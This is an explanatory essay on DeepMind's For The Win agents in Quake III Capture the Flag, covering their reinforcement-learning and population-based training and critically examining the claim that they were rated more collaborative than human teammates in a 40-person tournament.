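# DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents as teammates of human players

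## Capture the Flag, the For The Win agents and the collaboration claim

The For The Win (FTW) agents are programs that observe a game and choose actions in it. DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, trained them to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. The agents trained only in games with other agents. DeepMind then entered them in a tournament with 40 people and drew the teams at random, so a person could have an agent as a teammate, an opponent, or both. In *Capture the Flag*, a post on DeepMind's blog, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) reported that the agents won more often than the people did, and that in a survey of participants the agents "were rated more collaborative than human participants". The post doesn't give the wording of the survey questions, the rating scale or any figures.

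DeepMind announced the work in a blog post at the start of July 2018, and Wawro (2018), on the site Game Developer, pointed readers to it on 3 July. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) followed as a preprint the same month. The journal Science published its version, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), on 31 May 2019, a day after DeepMind updated the blog post. The update note lists two new sections, one on agents slowed to human-like reaction times and one on further game modes. The survey sentence is in neither section, so it probably dates from 2018 and concerns the original agents, without the added delay.

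### The game

Two teams start from bases at opposite ends of a map, and each base holds that team's flag. To score a capture, a player picks up the flag at the opposing base by touching it, carries it home and runs into their own team's flag. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

Players slow each other down by tagging, which means hitting an opponent with a disc gadget that replaces one of the original game's guns. A tagged player respawns, or reappears, at their own base after a delay. If they were carrying a flag, they drop it where they were tagged. The flag returns to its base immediately if a player from the team that owns it touches it first, but an opponent who reaches it first picks it up and can carry it on towards a capture.

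A capture counts only while the scorer's own flag is at base, because the player scores by running into it with the enemy flag. This rule does the most to make Capture the Flag a team game. Stealing a flag helps a team defend as well as attack, because its opponents cannot score until they get their flag back.

Suppose Ana and Ben play for Red. They both run to Blue's base at the start, and Ana picks up the Blue flag. Nobody is guarding the Red base, so a Blue player takes the Red flag. Ana gets home but cannot score because the Red flag is gone. The Blue carrier is also home and cannot score because Ana has the Blue flag. If Ana hunts for him, she risks being tagged and dropping the Blue flag, which a Blue player could then return with one touch. If she and Ben both wait at base, nobody recovers the Red flag. They need to split up, with Ana staying safe near the empty flag stand while Ben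 finds the Blue carrier, tags him and touches the dropped Red flag. The flag then returns to its stand, and Ana, already there, scores at once.

Ben has to work out his half of this alone. The screen shows him that his team holds one flag and has lost the other, but not whether Ana means to wait or to hunt. The same problem comes up at the start of a match, when the players leave their base open if both attack and never score if both defend. It comes up again after every capture, when Blue's flag reappears in Blue's base and a player who has stayed there can take it again immediately. Human players call this base camping, and Jaderberg and colleagues found the FTW agents doing it too.

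Ana and Ben would normally settle all this by talking. The agents could not send messages outside the game, and the tournament rules barred the human players from communicating with one another. A mixed team, meaning one human and one agent, could therefore coordinate only by watching the game and guessing well.

DeepMind's version also generates a new map for every match, so a pair cannot rely on a plan memorised for a particular map. Some maps are indoor mazes of rooms and corridors, and others are hilly outdoor landscapes with rocks and cacti.

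### Learning to play on a team

DeepMind trained the FTW agents by reinforcement learning, without giving them the rules or any of these tactics. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it earns more of a numerical reward. The algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action. An FTW agent's policy is a neural network that chooses, at each step, among 540 combinations of turning, looking up or down, moving, sidestepping, jumping and tagging.

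Written out, the aim of the training is to find a policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the match (4,500 steps in five minutes), and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the games that the policy produces. The factor $\gamma$, which DeepMind set at 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. At 15 steps a second, a reward one second away keeps about 86% of its value and a reward ten seconds away about 22%. At the start of a match, the final result therefore counts for almost nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that agents rewarded only for the result did not learn at all. Each FTW agent instead had an internal reward, a set of weights on events such as captures and tags. Population-based training tuned these weights towards winning by training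 many agents at once and replacing the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones.

Winning remained the goal that the internal reward served, and a team wins or loses together. In the preprint's formula for the goal, an agent's policy should maximise the probability that its team wins, given the policies of everyone else in the match. Both teammates get the same result, so neither can do well at the other's expense. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game. (The two teams, of course, have opposed interests; the common payoff holds only inside a team.)

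This narrows what "collaborative" can mean here. Ana and Ben may fail to coordinate, but their interests don't conflict. A teammate in Capture the Flag never has to share a prize, keep a promise against its own interest or give up a gain for a partner, so a high rating for collaboration isn't evidence of how an agent would behave if it had to.

Quake's default in-game scoreboard gives 6 points to the player who captures the flag and 5 to the teammate. Picking up the enemy flag earns the player 1 point and the teammate none. Someone playing for points therefore has a small reason to grab the flag personally that someone playing only to win doesn't have.

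An agent learning a team game also needs other players to train with. The simplest approach is self-play, in which the agent trains with and against copies of itself, so the same policy controls all four players in a two-against-two match. DeepMind tried self-play as a comparison, but it trained the FTW agents as a population of 30 and drew the teammates and opponents for each game from that population. This gave each agent a wider range of players to learn with. DeepMind brought in human players only for evaluation.

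A person who joins an FTW agent forms an ad hoc team with it, meaning a team whose members have not trained or planned together. Jaderberg and colleagues wanted policies that would still work when the map, team size or teammates changed. The collaboration claim is interesting mainly because the 40 participants had not played with the agents before, whereas the 30 agents had trained together and could adapt to one another's habits.

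### What each player sees

In a mixed team, the human player sees the game in more detail than the FTW agent and can aim more finely. The agent receives an image of 84 by 84 pixels 15 times a second. The people played on ordinary desktop computers, with a much sharper image that updated 60 times a second. IEEE Spectrum's description of the agent as seeing "the same screen a human player would see" is accurate about the point of view but not the detail.

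Jaderberg and colleagues found that 17% of human tags were made at long range (more than five map units), compared with 0.5% of the agents' tags, and suggested that the agents' coarser image might be responsible. People also cannot use everything that a display updating 60 times a second offers, because their eyes and hands respond far more slowly. According to the preprint, fair competition between people and machines is very hard to arrange in action games.

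Agents and people share one restriction, a first-person view 90 degrees wide that walls block for much of an indoor match. Neither teammate can see what the other sees. Ben may go a long time without seeing Ana and learn what she has been doing only when the flag display changes.

### Winning, cooperating and seeming cooperative

The blog post reports the survey result directly after the win rates and joins the two with "In fact", as though one confirmed the other. Whether the agents won, whether they cooperated, and whether they seemed cooperative to the people who played with them are three separate questions.

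Match results show whether the agents won, but not how. A player who tags quickly and accurately can win many matches with a partner who contributes little, and the team's score will look the same as if the two had worked together. *Human–AI collaboration*, a later study of people paired with AI agents in a task with shared targets, included an agent that ignored its human partner's intentions and acted as though it were playing alone. It had the best individual performance of all the agents in the study, but people performed worst when they played beside it.

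Useful evidence that the agents cooperated would come from their behaviour. It would show that one player's choices fit the other's, such as hunting when the other waits and waiting when the other hunts, and that the pair does better as a result than two equally skilled players who ignore each other. Jaderberg and colleagues did study the agents' behaviour, and in the blog post they describe agents that often followed their teammates at one stage of training, then did so less as they came to "cooperate in a more complementary manner".

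Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, would not call this collaboration in the human sense. According to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*, he objects that each agent merely responds to the conditions it observes, whereas human players can check in with each other by message or in conversation. This fairly describes how people normally play, but it is too strict a test for the tournament, where the human players could not talk either. By Riedl's standard, two humans on a team there were not collaborating any more than two agents were. His objection is a bigger problem for the survey. The agents outscored human teammates who could not communicate as they usually would, so the result cannot show how the agents would have compared with teammates who were free to speak.

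Ratings of how cooperative the agents seemed reflect the impressions of the people giving them. PBS reported that when players said which teammates they preferred, the majority were machines, but a player can prefer a teammate for being good at the game rather than for collaborating well. Participants also didn't know which of their teammates were agents, so they were judging only the play they saw on their own screens. An agent that follows its partner down a corridor is easy to notice and looks like company, even though it leaves the rest of the map empty. The partner might hardly see an agent that stays behind and keeps the flag safe for five minutes, though that agent may be doing more for the team.

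## How the agents were trained to play in teams

Each of the 30 FTW agents played about 450,000 two-against-two matches in training. At five minutes a match, that comes to more than four years of continuous play per agent.

### A training match

A match began with the choice of a map. Indoor matches used a new maze in one of two sizes, and outdoor matches used one of 1,000 landscapes that DeepMind had already generated. A matchmaking program then picked one agent at random and added three more from the population, favouring agents of similar skill.

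The program judged skill by Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess whose differences predict the chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues extended it to teams by assuming that a team's rating $R$ is the sum of its members' ratings:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{Blue beats Red}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_{\text{Blue}}-R_{\text{Red}})/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives Blue a 64% chance. To fill the match, the program looked at each remaining agent and took the probability $q$ that the first agent would beat it. It then gave that agent a chance of selection proportional to

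$$\exp\left(-\frac{(q-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

An agent was most likely to be matched with others of equal skill. An equally skilled agent was about seven times as likely to be selected as one that the first agent would beat five times in six, and about 90 times as likely as one that it would always beat. The aim was to keep results uncertain, because a learning program learns little from a match whose result is predictable.

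The program then split the four players into Red and Blue teams at random. Teammates and opponents therefore came from the same range of skill, and a teammate in one match could be an opponent in the next.

Each agent learned separately. After every 100 steps, or just under seven seconds of play, the game sent a record of each player's observations, actions and rewards to a program that trained only that player. The program updated the agent's network each time it had collected 32 of these records. It never received the teammate's view of the match, and no central controller assigned roles to the two players. DeepMind ran 1,920 matches in parallel.

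### The goal and the two levels of training

Written out for two against two, the chance of winning that each agent should maximise is

$$\mathbb{P}(\pi_0\text{'s team wins}\mid \omega,\pi_0,\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim(\pi_0,\ldots,\pi_3)}\Big[\{\pi_0,\pi_1\}\rhd\{\pi_2,\pi_3\}\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the agent's own policy, $\pi_1$ is its teammate's, and $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ are the opponents'. The symbol $\omega$ stands for the map and the random numbers that determine chance events in the match, and $\mathbf{a}$ stands for the four policies' actions. The operator $\rhd$ gives 1 if the pair on its left wins and 0 if it loses, with ties broken at random. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the actions.

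Who scored doesn't enter into it, so helping a teammate to capture a flag counts for as much as capturing one.

To get from that goal to frequent rewards, DeepMind split the problem into two levels. The inner level adjusts the policy to earn internal reward:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p)=\underset{\text{players, maps, actions}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_0)+\gamma\,\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_1)+\gamma^2\,\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_2)+\dots+\gamma^T\,\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_T)\Big]$$

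The outer level adjusts the internal reward itself, along with the settings of the learning process, to win matches:

$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p,\phi_p)=\underset{\text{players, maps}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\mathbb{P}(\text{the team of agent } p \text{ wins})\Big]$$

The subscript $p$ is the agent's number in the population, and $\pi_p$ is its policy. The labels under $\mathbb{E}$ show what each average covers, and "players" means the others that the matchmaking program picks. The probability of winning already averages over actions. At step $t$ the agent registers a game event $\rho_t$, and the table $\mathbf{w}_p$ turns that event into a reward. As before, $T$ is the match length and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent's hyperparameters, $\phi_p$, are settings such as the size of each adjustment to the network. In the outer expression, agent $p$ plays with the policy that the inner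 level produces from those rewards and settings.

Both expressions average over the other players in the match, so an agent's score at either level depends on how well it does across the teammates it draws. This averaging is the part of the mathematics most relevant to playing with strangers.

### Thirteen events and what they were worth

The table $\mathbf{w}_p$ has 13 entries, one for each event the game registers. The Quake column below gives the game's default points, which DeepMind used as a fixed reward for its comparison agents. The other column gives the signs DeepMind chose for the FTW agents' starting weights.

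| Event | Starting sign | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returns the team's flag | + | 0 |
| Agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
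| Opponent tags the agent while it carries the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent while it has no flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

Each starting weight was the sign in the table multiplied by a random number between 0.1 and 10. From the first game, an FTW agent therefore earned reward when its teammate picked up or returned a flag and lost reward when the opponents scored. Quake's points include neither this reward nor this penalty, so an agent trained on them gains from defence only when it tags someone or returns a flag itself.

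The list includes no event for a teammate tagging an opponent or an opponent tagging a teammate, so an agent could be rewarded for protecting a teammate only later, through events involving flags.

An invented example shows how much the teammate entries matter. An agent's teammate is carrying the enemy flag home. The agent can escort the carrier, or it can leave to tag an opponent who has no flag. Suppose the teammate has a 50% chance of completing the capture alone and a 90% chance with an escort, and suppose the tag is certain. With Quake's points, the escort adds

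$$(0.9-0.5)\times 5 = 2 \text{ points}$$

on average, against 1 point for the tag, so training favours the escort. Now set the weight on a teammate's capture to zero and leave everything else alone. The escort is worth $0.4\times 0=0$ and the tag is still worth 1, so training favours leaving. The second agent has no less ability to escort than the first. It simply earns nothing by doing so.

This calculation leaves out the discount factor, which matters a good deal here because the agent is rewarded for a tag at once but for a capture only when the teammate gets home. If that takes ten seconds, the escort's 2 points shrink to about 0.44, and the tag is the better choice even with Quake's points. The two choices are equally good at a delay of about 4.6 seconds. For a capture ten seconds away, escorting is better only if the weight on a teammate's capture is more than 11 times the weight on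 a tag. A fixed table of rewards that seems to favor helping teammates can therefore still train an agent to abandon them, which is a reason to let the weights change.

Jaderberg and colleagues chart three of the 13 reward weights during training, and all three changed. The reward for picking up the enemy flag started large and shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. None of the three concerns a teammate, so the chart doesn't show whether the agents ended up rewarded more or less for their teammates' successes.

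In the blog post, Jaderberg and colleagues describe the agents as learning "from a single reinforcement signal per match", which was the match result. This is true of the outer level of training, but at the inner level DeepMind supplied a list of 13 events and decided beforehand which were good and which were bad. A teammate's successes counted as good.

### Copying the stronger agents

The outer level used population-based training, which Jaderberg had introduced with other colleagues in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). In the general method, a group of networks trains in parallel. From time to time, the program replaces a weaker member's weights and hyperparameters with copies of a stronger member's, a step called exploit. It then changes the copied hyperparameters at random, a step called explore. Training continues from there, so the whole search takes about as long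 as a single training run.

The program periodically compared an FTW agent with another from the population by estimating how a team of two copies of the first would do against two copies of the second. According to the preprint, an agent copied the other if its estimated chance of winning was "less than 70%". This wording is probably loose, because taken literally it would count an evenly matched agent as the loser. More likely, an agent copied a rival that had at least a 70% chance of beating it. Because the formula counts each rating twice in such a match, that corresponds to a gap of about 74 Elo points between the two agents.

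The losing agent copied the winner's policy, internal reward table and hyperparameters. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, so a weight of 5 might become 4 or 6. If the program decided each change independently, about half of all copies kept all 13 reward weights unchanged. The agent then played at least 1,000 games before the program could alter it again, which gave the new values time to affect its play.

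If an agent's reward weight for a teammate's capture happens to rise, reinforcement learning shifts its policy towards escorting carriers. If its teams then win more often, its Elo rating rises, and weaker agents eventually copy both its policy and its weight. An agent whose teams win less often falls behind and may copy another agent instead. This process adjusts the weight through match results, so DeepMind did not have to set the value of an escort by hand.

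DeepMind chose whether each reward weight was positive or negative, and competition between the agents determined only its size. The search changed the weights in steps of 20%, which can shrink a positive number but cannot make it negative, so no FTW agent could end up being penalized when its teammate captured a flag.

The ratings used to choose which agents to copy favored those that were useful to a range of partners, because an agent raised its rating by winning with whichever teammates the matchmaking gave it. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, so the formula doesn't account for two players who suit each other unusually well.

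Population-based training has a known weakness, which *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes as greediness. The method favours whatever improves performance soon, which can leave performance lower later in training. The paper's example is the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. People who tune it by hand often keep it high for a large part of training, but population-based training lowers it too early. Jaderberg and colleagues list the same greediness among the limitations of their own work. A style of team play that takes many games to become effective could disappear if its agent copied a stronger rival before the style began to win matches.

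### Two speeds and a memory

A single screen image doesn't show what happened earlier, so the FTW agent's policy includes recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

There are two of them. The fast network updates at every step. The slow one updates once every 5 to 19 steps, or roughly every third of a second to every second and a quarter, and population-based training tuned the interval. The slow network produces a forecast: a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over a set of numbers, $\mathbf{z}_t$, from which the agent chooses its next action. The fast network takes in the latest image and produces its own distribution, $\mathbb{Q}$, over the same numbers. The agent draws $\mathbf{z}_t$ from $\mathbb{Q}$. Training then maximises

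$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}[R_t]-D_{\text{KL}}[\mathbb{Q}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}]$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted internal reward from step $t$ onwards and $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $\mathbb{Q}$ departs from $\mathbb{P}$. The agent can depart from the slow forecast when something new happens, such as an opponent coming round a corner, but each departure costs something. A policy that changed direction 15 times a second for no good reason would pay that cost all the time. The design encourages actions that hang together over a second or so, and these are presumably also easier for a teammate to read.

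The agent also has an external memory that its networks can write to and read from during a match. On indoor maps, once an agent had found the entrances to the two bases, it mostly recalled memories it had formed at those entrances. This is useful on a map the agent has never seen, where it has to learn every route during the match.

The networks also learned from two side tasks that did not involve a teammate: predicting upcoming rewards and controlling changes in the pixels of the image.

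### What happened when DeepMind removed parts

DeepMind trained simpler versions of the agent to find out which parts of this design mattered, a procedure called ablation. The simplest version, trained by self-play, learned nothing when match results were its only reward. With Quake's points as the reward, it became a competent player, but its rating levelled off below that of strong human players, meaning the best fifth of the tournament's participants. The full FTW agents passed the average human rating after roughly 100,000 games and the strong human rating after roughly 180,000.

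Jaderberg and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to teamwork. In a variant called fetch, two players collect flags on an unfamiliar indoor map with no opponents. Each team consisted of two copies of the same agent, and the versions differed by one training ingredient at a time:

- Self-play with Quake's points scored 9 flags per match.
- Training in a population, still with Quake's points, scored 14.
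- Replacing Quake's points with evolved internal rewards raised this to 23.
- Adding the fast and slow networks, which completes the FTW agent, raised it to 37.

Quake's own scripted bots scored 14. A version of the agent without the two speeds, trained only on fetch, scored 30. The full agent outscored that version even though it had never trained on fetch.

In fetch, which the preprint presents as a measure of the ability to cooperate while navigating, the flag count doesn't separate cooperation from individual navigation skill. Two players who cover the same ground waste each other's time, but an agent that finds its way around a maze faster will also score more, whatever its partner does. Each agent also played beside its own copy, so the scores don't measure how well it would play with an unfamiliar partner.

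The self-play agent trained without varied partners and without population-based training, which DeepMind turned off because there was only one policy to train. The improvement from 9 with self-play to 14 with a population could therefore come from playing with different teammates, from better hyperparameters, or from both. None of the ablations sets only the teammate weights in the table to zero, so the escort example only illustrates how the rewards work, and the size of the effect in real training is unknown.

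### What the training left out

The agents trained without human partners or messages. They also had no recordings of human play to imitate, which many game-playing programs start from, and no separate model of what other players were likely to do.

The agents were also not rewarded for pleasing a teammate. None of the 13 events records whether a partner found the agent helpful, predictable or pleasant to play with. An agent lost no reward for taking a flag its partner was about to take, and it gained none for covering its partner's retreat unless flags or tags followed. If the people in the tournament found the agents collaborative, that was a by-product of training to win.

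### Thirty partners and their shared habits

An agent that always trains with the same partner can pick up habits that work only with that partner. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues measured this effect in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They repeated the same two-player training several times, changing only the random numbers at the start, and then paired players from different runs. In one small, simple game, swapping partners reduced the players' expected reward by 34.2%. Training players against a mixture of policies cut that loss to 5.5%. In two other games, where the players had little need to coordinate, swapping partners did no harm.

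Training with changing partners discourages habits that suit only one kind of partner, because it averages results across partners. In a hypothetical example, one policy always attacks, and its team wins 80% of matches when its partner defends but only 40% when its partner also attacks. A second policy watches its partner and takes whichever role is left open, and its team wins 65% of matches with either kind of partner. An agent whose partner always defends does better with the first policy. If half its partners attack and half defend, the first policy wins 60% of matches on average and the second wins 65%, so training favours the second. The same kind of averaging applies to the FTW agents' internal reward, over partners that are also changing as they learn.

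An experiment supports training agents in a population, though most of the gain came from the first few partners. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) built a simpler Capture the Flag on a flat grid and changed only the number of agents that trained together. A single agent in self-play reached an Elo rating of 751, while populations of two, four, eight and 16 reached 936, 1,042, 1,123 and 1,145. Training on more maps also helped. Ratings on unseen maps rose from 258 after training on one map to 1,349 after training on 1,000, and barely changed with more.

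Each Capture the Flag team in the tests consisted of two agents from the same population, so the ratings show that larger populations produced stronger teams against unfamiliar opponents, but they don't measure how well agents played with unfamiliar teammates. The same study's results for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, are more relevant because each agent had to work with a partner from a different population. Agents from larger populations did better in that game as well. In two further games, one about harvesting apples and one about avoiding collisions, population size made no difference to the agents' rewards.

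Even 30 partners may be less varied than they seem. Every time an FTW agent copied a stronger one, the two briefly had the same policy, and over thousands of games the descendants of a few successful agents could replace the rest. The blog post includes a family tree of these copying events, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as another limitation.

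Agents that learn together can also come to play alike without any copying. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) give the example of two players who meet head-on and can pass only if both step to their left or both step to their right. A population that trains together has an incentive to settle on one side, and a newcomer who steps to the other collides with its members. Strouse and colleagues note that the Capture the Flag agents cooperated with people in a competitive team game, but warn that in purely cooperative games, training a population together tends to make its members play alike.

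The FTW agents were also all highly skilled, which could matter when they played with human partners. Matchmaking favoured partners of similar strength, and on DeepMind's chart the agents' ratings were above those of strong human players for roughly the last 270,000 games of training. The agents therefore spent more than half their training with partners who were better at the game than almost any human they would later play with.

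## The tournament: how human, agent and mixed teams performed

DeepMind recruited 40 people who had played first-person video games and split them into five groups of eight, each of which played its own tournament. After hearing the rules, everyone played two warm-up games against Bot 3, the middle of five skill levels for Quake's scripted bots, and then seven games that counted.

In each of those seven games, a person had one teammate and two opponents, all drawn at random. Each could be another person, an FTW agent or a simplified agent without the fast and slow networks. Jaderberg and colleagues did not tell people which kinds of player they had drawn or let them communicate with one another. The agents ran on the same desktop computers the people used, without slowing the game.

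The matches took place in newly generated indoor mazes, in the larger of the two sizes used for training. Neither the people nor the agents had seen these mazes before, but the agents had trained on a huge number of others from the same generator. The people had ten minutes to warm up.

Forty people played seven games each, filling 280 player places. Each match included between one and four people, so the tournament had between 70 and 280 matches. With two kinds of agent and two groups of people (strong and average), there are 49 possible pairings of teams that include at least one person. Even with 280 matches, each pairing would have come up fewer than six times on average.

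Seven games are too few to rate one person reliably, so Jaderberg and colleagues pooled the top 20% of players by individual performance as "strong" (eight people) and the remaining 80% as "average" (32 people). If they sorted people by their tournament results, as seems likely, the strong group's rating is probably somewhat too high. If 40 equally skilled people each played seven evenly matched games, the top fifth or so would win about three-quarters of theirs by luck alone.

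### Results

Two FTW agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two people did, or about one more every 19 seconds of a five-minute match. In fetch, which had mazes of the same size but no opponents, two FTW agents collected 37 flags per match.

Part of the margin may come from base camping. A team that controls its opponents' base can score several times in quick succession, so a moderate difference in skill could produce a very large difference in flags captured.

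PBS reported that mixed teams of one person and one agent captured more flags on average than pairs of people, as did pairs of agents. But Jaderberg and colleagues put a mixed team's chance of beating two agents at 5%, and they never saw two people beat two agents.

The preprint gives a mixed team of one human and one agent a 5% chance of beating two agents, so two agents would win about 19 matches out of 20. Some news coverage got this backwards. Mayersen's *AI doesn't just beat humans in Quake III, it's more cooperative, too*, on the technology site TechSpot, called the mixed team the best combination, with a 5% higher probability of winning than two agents. Kotaku Australia made the same mistake.

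The press also reported win probabilities that are easy to misread. Slashdot's *DeepMind's AI Agents Exceed 'Human-Level' Gameplay In Quake III*, quoting The Verge, gave 74% for teams of agents, 52% for strong human players and 43% for average ones. PCGamesN's *Google trained AI for four years to beat the best Quake 3* gave the first two figures and added that larger teams of agents won about 65%. These cannot be the results of agent pairs against human pairs, because the human pairs never won.

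The percentages most likely come from a chart in the preprint's supplement. The chart covers teams of one to four players drawn at random from a pool of agents, people and scripted bots. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that the FTW agents in that chart won over 70% of the time in most scenarios. If the percentages do come from that chart, 74% is how often an FTW agent's team won with randomly drawn teammates and opponents, some of them very weak.

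### What the Elo formula predicts

Jaderberg and colleagues rated people on the same Elo scale as the agents, so the team formula from the matchmaking also gives predictions for human and mixed teams. It turns $D$, one team's total rating minus the other's, into the first team's chance of winning, $P$. Write $A$ for an agent's rating and $H$ for a person's. When a mixed team plays two agents,

$$D=(A+H)-(A+A)=H-A$$

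There is an agent on each side, and the two cancel out. The formula gives the mixed team the same chance as the person would have alone against a single agent. For two equally skilled people against two agents, the difference is twice as large:

$$D=(H+H)-(A+A)=2(H-A)$$

If people are weaker than agents, the formula will always predict that a person does better against two agents with an agent as a teammate than with another person.

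For actual numbers, PCGamesN reported ratings of just under 1,600 for the agents, just over 1,300 for strong human players and about 1,050 for average ones. Rounded to 1,600, 1,300 and 1,050, they serve to illustrate how the formula works. The gap between an agent and an average person is then 550 points, and an average person with an agent has this chance of beating two agents:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{550/400}}\approx\frac{1}{1+23.7}\approx 4\%$$

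The same calculation for each possible team gives:

| Team playing two FTW agents | Rating difference | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and strong human | −300 | 15% |
| Agent and average human | −550 | 4% |
| Two strong humans | −600 | 3% |
| Strong human and average human | −850 | 0.7% |
| Two average humans | −1,100 | 0.2% |

With one strong player for every four average ones, mixed teams would win about 6% of their matches against two agents, and pairs of people would win about 0.5%. In a tournament of this size, mixed teams would most likely win a few of these matches and pairs of people would win none, which is what Jaderberg and colleagues observed.

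This agreement isn't an independent test of the formula, because ratings fitted to a set of results should reproduce them fairly well. Jaderberg and colleagues choose the ratings that make the recorded results most probable, counting a draw as half a win. The human ratings must rest largely on the tournament, so the matches that mixed teams lost to agent pairs helped produce the 550-point gap.

Adding up individual ratings also hides teamwork. When two pairs of players meet and all four players are rated 1,200, each pair has a total of 2,400, so the formula predicts an even match. But the players in one pair might both like to attack, while those in the other divide attack and defence. If the second pair wins three matches in four, its teamwork is worth about 190 points. The formula has no term for teamwork, so the fitting procedure has to add those points to the two players' individual ratings,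 as though each were better at the game.

### Cooperating with a person or carrying one

Jaderberg and colleagues take the 5% result to suggest that the agents are "capable of cooperating with never seen before teammates, such as humans". They are comparing mixed teams, which sometimes beat two agents, with pairs of people, which never did.

The comparison would look the same if a strong player were only making up for a weak one. Suppose an agent ignored its human partner and played its usual game. With one excellent player and one ordinary one, the pair would lose to two excellent players nearly every time, but it would win more often than two ordinary players would. The additive formula, which assumes no special ability to work together, also predicts that only mixed teams will win occasionally.

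To look for cooperation, one could add a term to each team's rating for how well its members play together, $c_{AH}$ for a mixed team and $c_{AA}$ for two agents:

$$D=(A+H+c_{AH})-(2A+c_{AA})=(H-A)+(c_{AH}-c_{AA})$$

A win rate of 5% corresponds to $D\approx-512$. With the illustrative gap of 550 points, $c_{AH}-c_{AA}$ is about 38 points, which would mean the mixed team worked together slightly better than the two agents did.

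That estimate is too uncertain to rely on. If the 5% came from one win in 20 matches, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.1% to 25%. The teamwork term could then be anything from a penalty of about 600 points to a bonus of about 360. The contrast with the human pairs would be just as uncertain, because only one match separates one win in 20 from none.

Even with thousands of matches, the mixed team's record against two agents would measure only the difference between the two teamwork terms. The FTW agents had trained together and might have been exceptionally good at cooperating with one another. If so, a person and an agent could cooperate well and still get a negative score.

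Mixed teams did better than teams of two people, so the agent's skill helped more than any difficulty in playing with a human hurt. This counts against the possibility that the agents depended so heavily on their shared habits that a human partner would completely disrupt their play. In this limited sense, Jaderberg and colleagues can fairly say that the agents coped with human teammates.

A fairer test would keep the partner's skill constant. One suitable partner is Bot 4, the second-strongest level of scripted bot, which Jaderberg and colleagues typically fix at 1,000 points as a reference for other ratings. An average person is rated close to that, at 1,050. If an FTW agent won more often with an average person than with a similarly rated bot, that would be evidence that the agent and the person were combining well. The comparison would be imperfect because the bots can read the map and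 all players' positions directly from the game, but it would at least separate the effect of the partner's skill from how well the two play together.

### Speed and accuracy

The agents had faster reactions and better aim than the people, so it is unclear how much of their advantage was tactical. In matches against Bot 3, Jaderberg and colleagues measured the time from when an opponent at close range first appeared on a player's screen to when the player tried to tag them. The average was 258 milliseconds for FTW agents and 559 for people. For successful tags, the averages were 233 and 627 milliseconds.

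These response times are only a rough measure of reactions, because a player may already be turning towards the place where an opponent appears. They also do little to explain differences in skill among the human players, because strong and average players did not differ significantly in response time.

The agents' tags hit 80% of the time and the people's 48%. To find out how much this difference in accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues made the game ignore some of the agents' tags at random. As the agents' accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, their win rate against a team of Bot 3s fell from 100% to 90%. Even with accuracy similar to a person's, the agents won more often than people did against the same bots.

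With worse aim, however, the agents' average lead in flags was about the same as the people's, according to a remark in brackets in the preprint. This suggests that much of the 16-flag gap could come from accurate tagging. But the agents had learned to play with good aim and had no chance to adjust when it got worse. An agent trained with poor aim might have learned to avoid fights, so the test probably underestimates what such an agent could do.

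Ignoring tags also made the agents slower to hit their opponents. Their win rate fell only when the average time to a successful tag went above 375 milliseconds, and it was 85% at 448 milliseconds. The human average was 627 milliseconds, so the agents in the test were still much faster than people. Bot 3 was also an easy opponent. The agents normally won every match against it, so an agent could get noticeably worse and still win nearly every time.

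For the 2019 update, DeepMind trained new agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late, or four of their own time steps, and could learn to compensate for the delay. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents and intermediate players won 12%. People recruited to look for weaknesses in the agents won 30%. The blog post places the delay in a further study, although PBS and Mayersen both describe it as part of the original tournament.

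People's 21% win rate against the delayed agents is much higher than the 3% that the illustrative ratings imply for two strong people against the original agents, so the delay may well have weakened the agents. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because DeepMind's results for the delayed agents include some that played as teammates of people, and the win rates don't separate people with an agent teammate from people without one.

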